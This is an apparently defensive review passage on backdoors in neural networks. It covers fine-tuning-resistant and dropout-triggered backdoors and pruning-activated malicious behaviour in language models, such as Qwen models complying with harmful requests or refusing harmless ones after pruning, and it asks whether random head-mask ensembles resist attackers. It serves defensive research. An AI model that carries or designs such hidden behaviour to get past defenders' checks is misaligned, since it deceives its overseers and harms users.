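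Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, produced image classifiers with this property. Their attacker controls the whole training process and looks for weights that can change somewhat without affecting the backdoor. With a small coloured square as the trigger, fine-tuning on clean images gave these results:

| Dataset | Success rate, ordinary backdoor | Success rate, change-tolerant backdoor |
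|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.79% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 3.09% | 100% |
| ImageNet-10 | 10.47% | 70% to 88% |

The ranges come from different versions of the attack. Longer fine-tuning did not weaken the attack on the two datasets with smaller images, where the success rate stayed at 100% for up to 200 passes over the defender's data. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time after fine-tuning.

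Pham and colleagues tested pruning only briefly. They removed filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern) one by one from the last layers of three kinds of network. The change-tolerant backdoors generally resisted this better than ordinary ones, but the researchers only plot the results as curves, without giving success rates for specific amounts of pruning.

These results are more worrying for the fine-tuning step of a random ensemble than for the pruning step. Setting half of a model's heads to zero changes the model much more than a typical round of fine-tuning, and may push the weights out of the region where the backdoor works. But if the backdoor survives the mask, fine-tuning on clean data may not remove it.

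### Models that misbehave when parts are missing

Pruning can also activate a backdoor. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers that give the attacker's answer when certain neurons are switched off, without needing a trigger in the input. The attacker leaves dropout on while the model is in use and repeats a query until those neurons happen to drop out.

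If each neuron drops out with probability *r*, and the backdoor requires *N* particular neurons to be missing, the ideal chance of activation is

*rᴺ*

With one target neuron and a dropout rate of 0.1%, the chance of activating the backdoor is one in 1,000 per query. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded at least once for about 46% of images within 500 queries, 80% within 1,500 and 92% within 2,500. The formula predicts 39%, 78% and 92%. Across three datasets, accuracy on ordinary queries was only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points lower than that of clean models.

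The attack was much harder when it required more neurons to drop out. With dropout at 10% on a dataset of celebrity faces, a backdoor with one target neuron always succeeded within 500 queries, whereas one with 50 target neurons succeeded for only 15% of images within 5,000 queries. That 15% is still far more than the formula predicts, since the chance of all 50 dropping out together is practically zero. Losing some of the target neurons may have been enough, or dropout may have caused ordinary mistakes that happened to match the answer the attacker wanted.

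Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, showed that pruning can activate malicious behaviour in language models. Their models contain the malicious behaviour and a correction that suppresses it. Standard pruning methods tend to remove the correction and keep the behaviour. The attacker does not know which of three common methods the user will choose, how many weights it will remove or what text will be used to calibrate it.

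The three methods all try to remove unimportant weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones, Wanda also considers how strong an input each weight receives, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B misbehaved, with the rate for the same model without the attack in brackets:

| Behaviour | Before pruning | Magnitude, 20% removed | SparseGPT, 50% removed | Wanda, 50% removed |
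|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 9.3% (7.7%) | 95.7% (8.0%) | 86.7% (17.3%) | 93.0% (22.0%) |
| Refuses harmless requests | 1.1% (0.4%) | 93.9% (0.3%) | 67.8% (1.1%) | 98.4% (1.7%) |
| Mentions "McDonald's" | 0.1% (0.0%) | 92.2% (0.0%) | 62.1% (0.0%) | 99.5% (0.0%) |

Safety tests before pruning would have found almost nothing wrong, and the attacked models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. The attack's strength varied. When SparseGPT removed two of every four consecutive weights from Llama3.1-8B, the attacked model complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for the original model pruned the same way.

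Fine-tuning did not reliably undo the damage either. Fine-tuning on general instruction data improved the pruned Qwen model's abilities but left the harmful compliance in place. Adding examples of refusals to harmful requests brought compliance close to zero after only five training steps. That works if the user knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but the user of a random ensemble usually does not.

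### Would random masks activate these models?

Egashira and colleagues tested pruning methods that select weights by importance rather than at random. Their attack works because the attacker can predict which weights these methods will remove. In most cases, the user's pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that held the correction.

Restoring these weights largely stopped the attack. With Wanda, putting exactly the right 5% of weights back into the pruned Qwen model reduced harmful compliance from 93.0% to 14.0%. When the researchers had to guess which weights to restore using only the published model, compliance fell only to 75.3%. The attack therefore depends on whether the correction survives, not just on how many weights are missing.

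This suggests that random head pruning would not reliably activate such a model. A mask that removes half the heads would delete both the malicious and the corrective weights in those heads, and leave both in the other heads and the feed-forward layers. The balance between them could still shift in some ensemble members, but no experiment has measured how often. Removing individual weights at random would also leave part of the correction in place, but it would probably ruin a large language model first. Even magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, cut the unattacked Qwen model's average benchmark score from 71.2% to 24.6% when half the weights were removed.

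*Silent Until Sparse* (2025) offers more direct evidence that an unexpected mask can leave such a backdoor inactive. Its backdoor activates when the user zeroes two of every four consecutive weights. A different pruning method, CLP, never activated the backdoor but did not remove it, and it still worked as intended when the user applied the expected method afterwards. Running an ensemble with many members takes a lot of compute, so a defender may want to compress them with a standard method. That could activate the same hidden behaviour in every member, in which case a vote would not help.

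### What randomness gives the defender

An attacker cannot know in advance which heads a properly random mask will remove, which is an advantage over fixed pruning rules. Voting adds to this advantage when the backdoor activates only if an exact set of heads is missing.

Suppose that a BERT model misbehaves only when five particular heads are all missing, and that each mask removes 72 of the 144 heads. About 2.9% of masks remove all five. If a single model draws a fresh mask for every query, an attacker who sends the same input 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If eleven members with independent masks vote on each query, the attacker's chance is less than one in a million per query.

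This holds only if the defender controls the random number generator. Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker who fixes the model's random seed can count the queries and predict when the backdoor will activate. The defender should therefore not use masks, or code for drawing them, that come with a downloaded model.

The protection disappears if the backdoor does not depend on an exact set of heads being missing. If the model misbehaves when any one of the five heads is missing, 97% of masks activate the backdoor, and its output wins nearly every vote. Removing only 43 heads still activates it in about 83% of members. If this affected ordinary inputs, the defender would notice the poor accuracy on clean validation data. A more dangerous model would misbehave only when a head is missing and the text contains a trigger. Nobody appears to have built one for attention heads, but the possibility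 makes the removal rate hard to choose, because removing more heads weakens backdoors that rely on those heads but also makes backdoors triggered by missing heads more likely to activate.

More generally, an attacker can design a backdoor to work on average over the masks a defender is likely to draw, without predicting any member's mask. If it works under more than half of those masks for a given input, a large ensemble's vote will probably produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Keeping the drawn masks secret does not prevent this, because the attacker can practise on other masks from the same distribution.

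Attackers have already managed something similar with standard pruning. The models of Egashira and colleagues misbehaved after pruning with several methods and removal rates, although the attack worked poorly for some combinations. For image classifiers, *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports success rates after pruning above 89% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on GTSRB, even when the attacker knows only that the pruning rate will be in a reasonable range. Evaluators also later broke stochastic activation pruning, a defense that used randomness attackers could not predict.

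It is not known how hard it would be to design a backdoor that survives random head masks. Making it work under most masks might lower clean accuracy, or make the ensemble members agree so strongly on triggered inputs that a defender notices. But the PSBD experiments showed that an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier can survive random dropout almost every time, so the attacker may not need to do much.

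### Testing against an informed attacker

A fair test would give the attacker the removal rate, the number of members, the fine-tuning settings and the voting rule, and withhold only the defender's random draw. It would include attackers with and without the user's dataset, since access to it made a large difference to PURE's results against LWP. At least one attacker should optimise the backdoor for random masks, and another should also prepare it for the fine-tuning that follows. If the defender draws fresh masks, the test should allow the attacker repeated queries.

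To catch behaviour that pruning activates, researchers would need to test the suspect model before and after pruning, on inputs with and without triggers. They should also prune and test a clean model in the same way, because pruning alone can do harm, as Wanda pruning did to the unattacked Qwen model.

The test should report results for each member and for the vote, across several removal rates, several ensemble sizes and many random draws. It should also include fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, which did better than the ensemble on BERT.

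Liu and colleagues suggest a simple way to compare defenses when the attacker can adapt. They subtract the attack success rate from clean accuracy and calculate this score for every pairing of attack and defense. For their speech-recognition system, the scores were:

| Defense | Original backdoor | Pruning-aware backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

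An informed attacker will choose the attack with the lowest score against the defense in use, so each defense should be judged by its lowest score in the table, which is 0.468 for fine-tuning and 0.968 for the combination. A similar table for the random ensemble would need columns for backdoors trained to survive random masks and for backdoors activated by missing heads. Researchers have not yet measured either.
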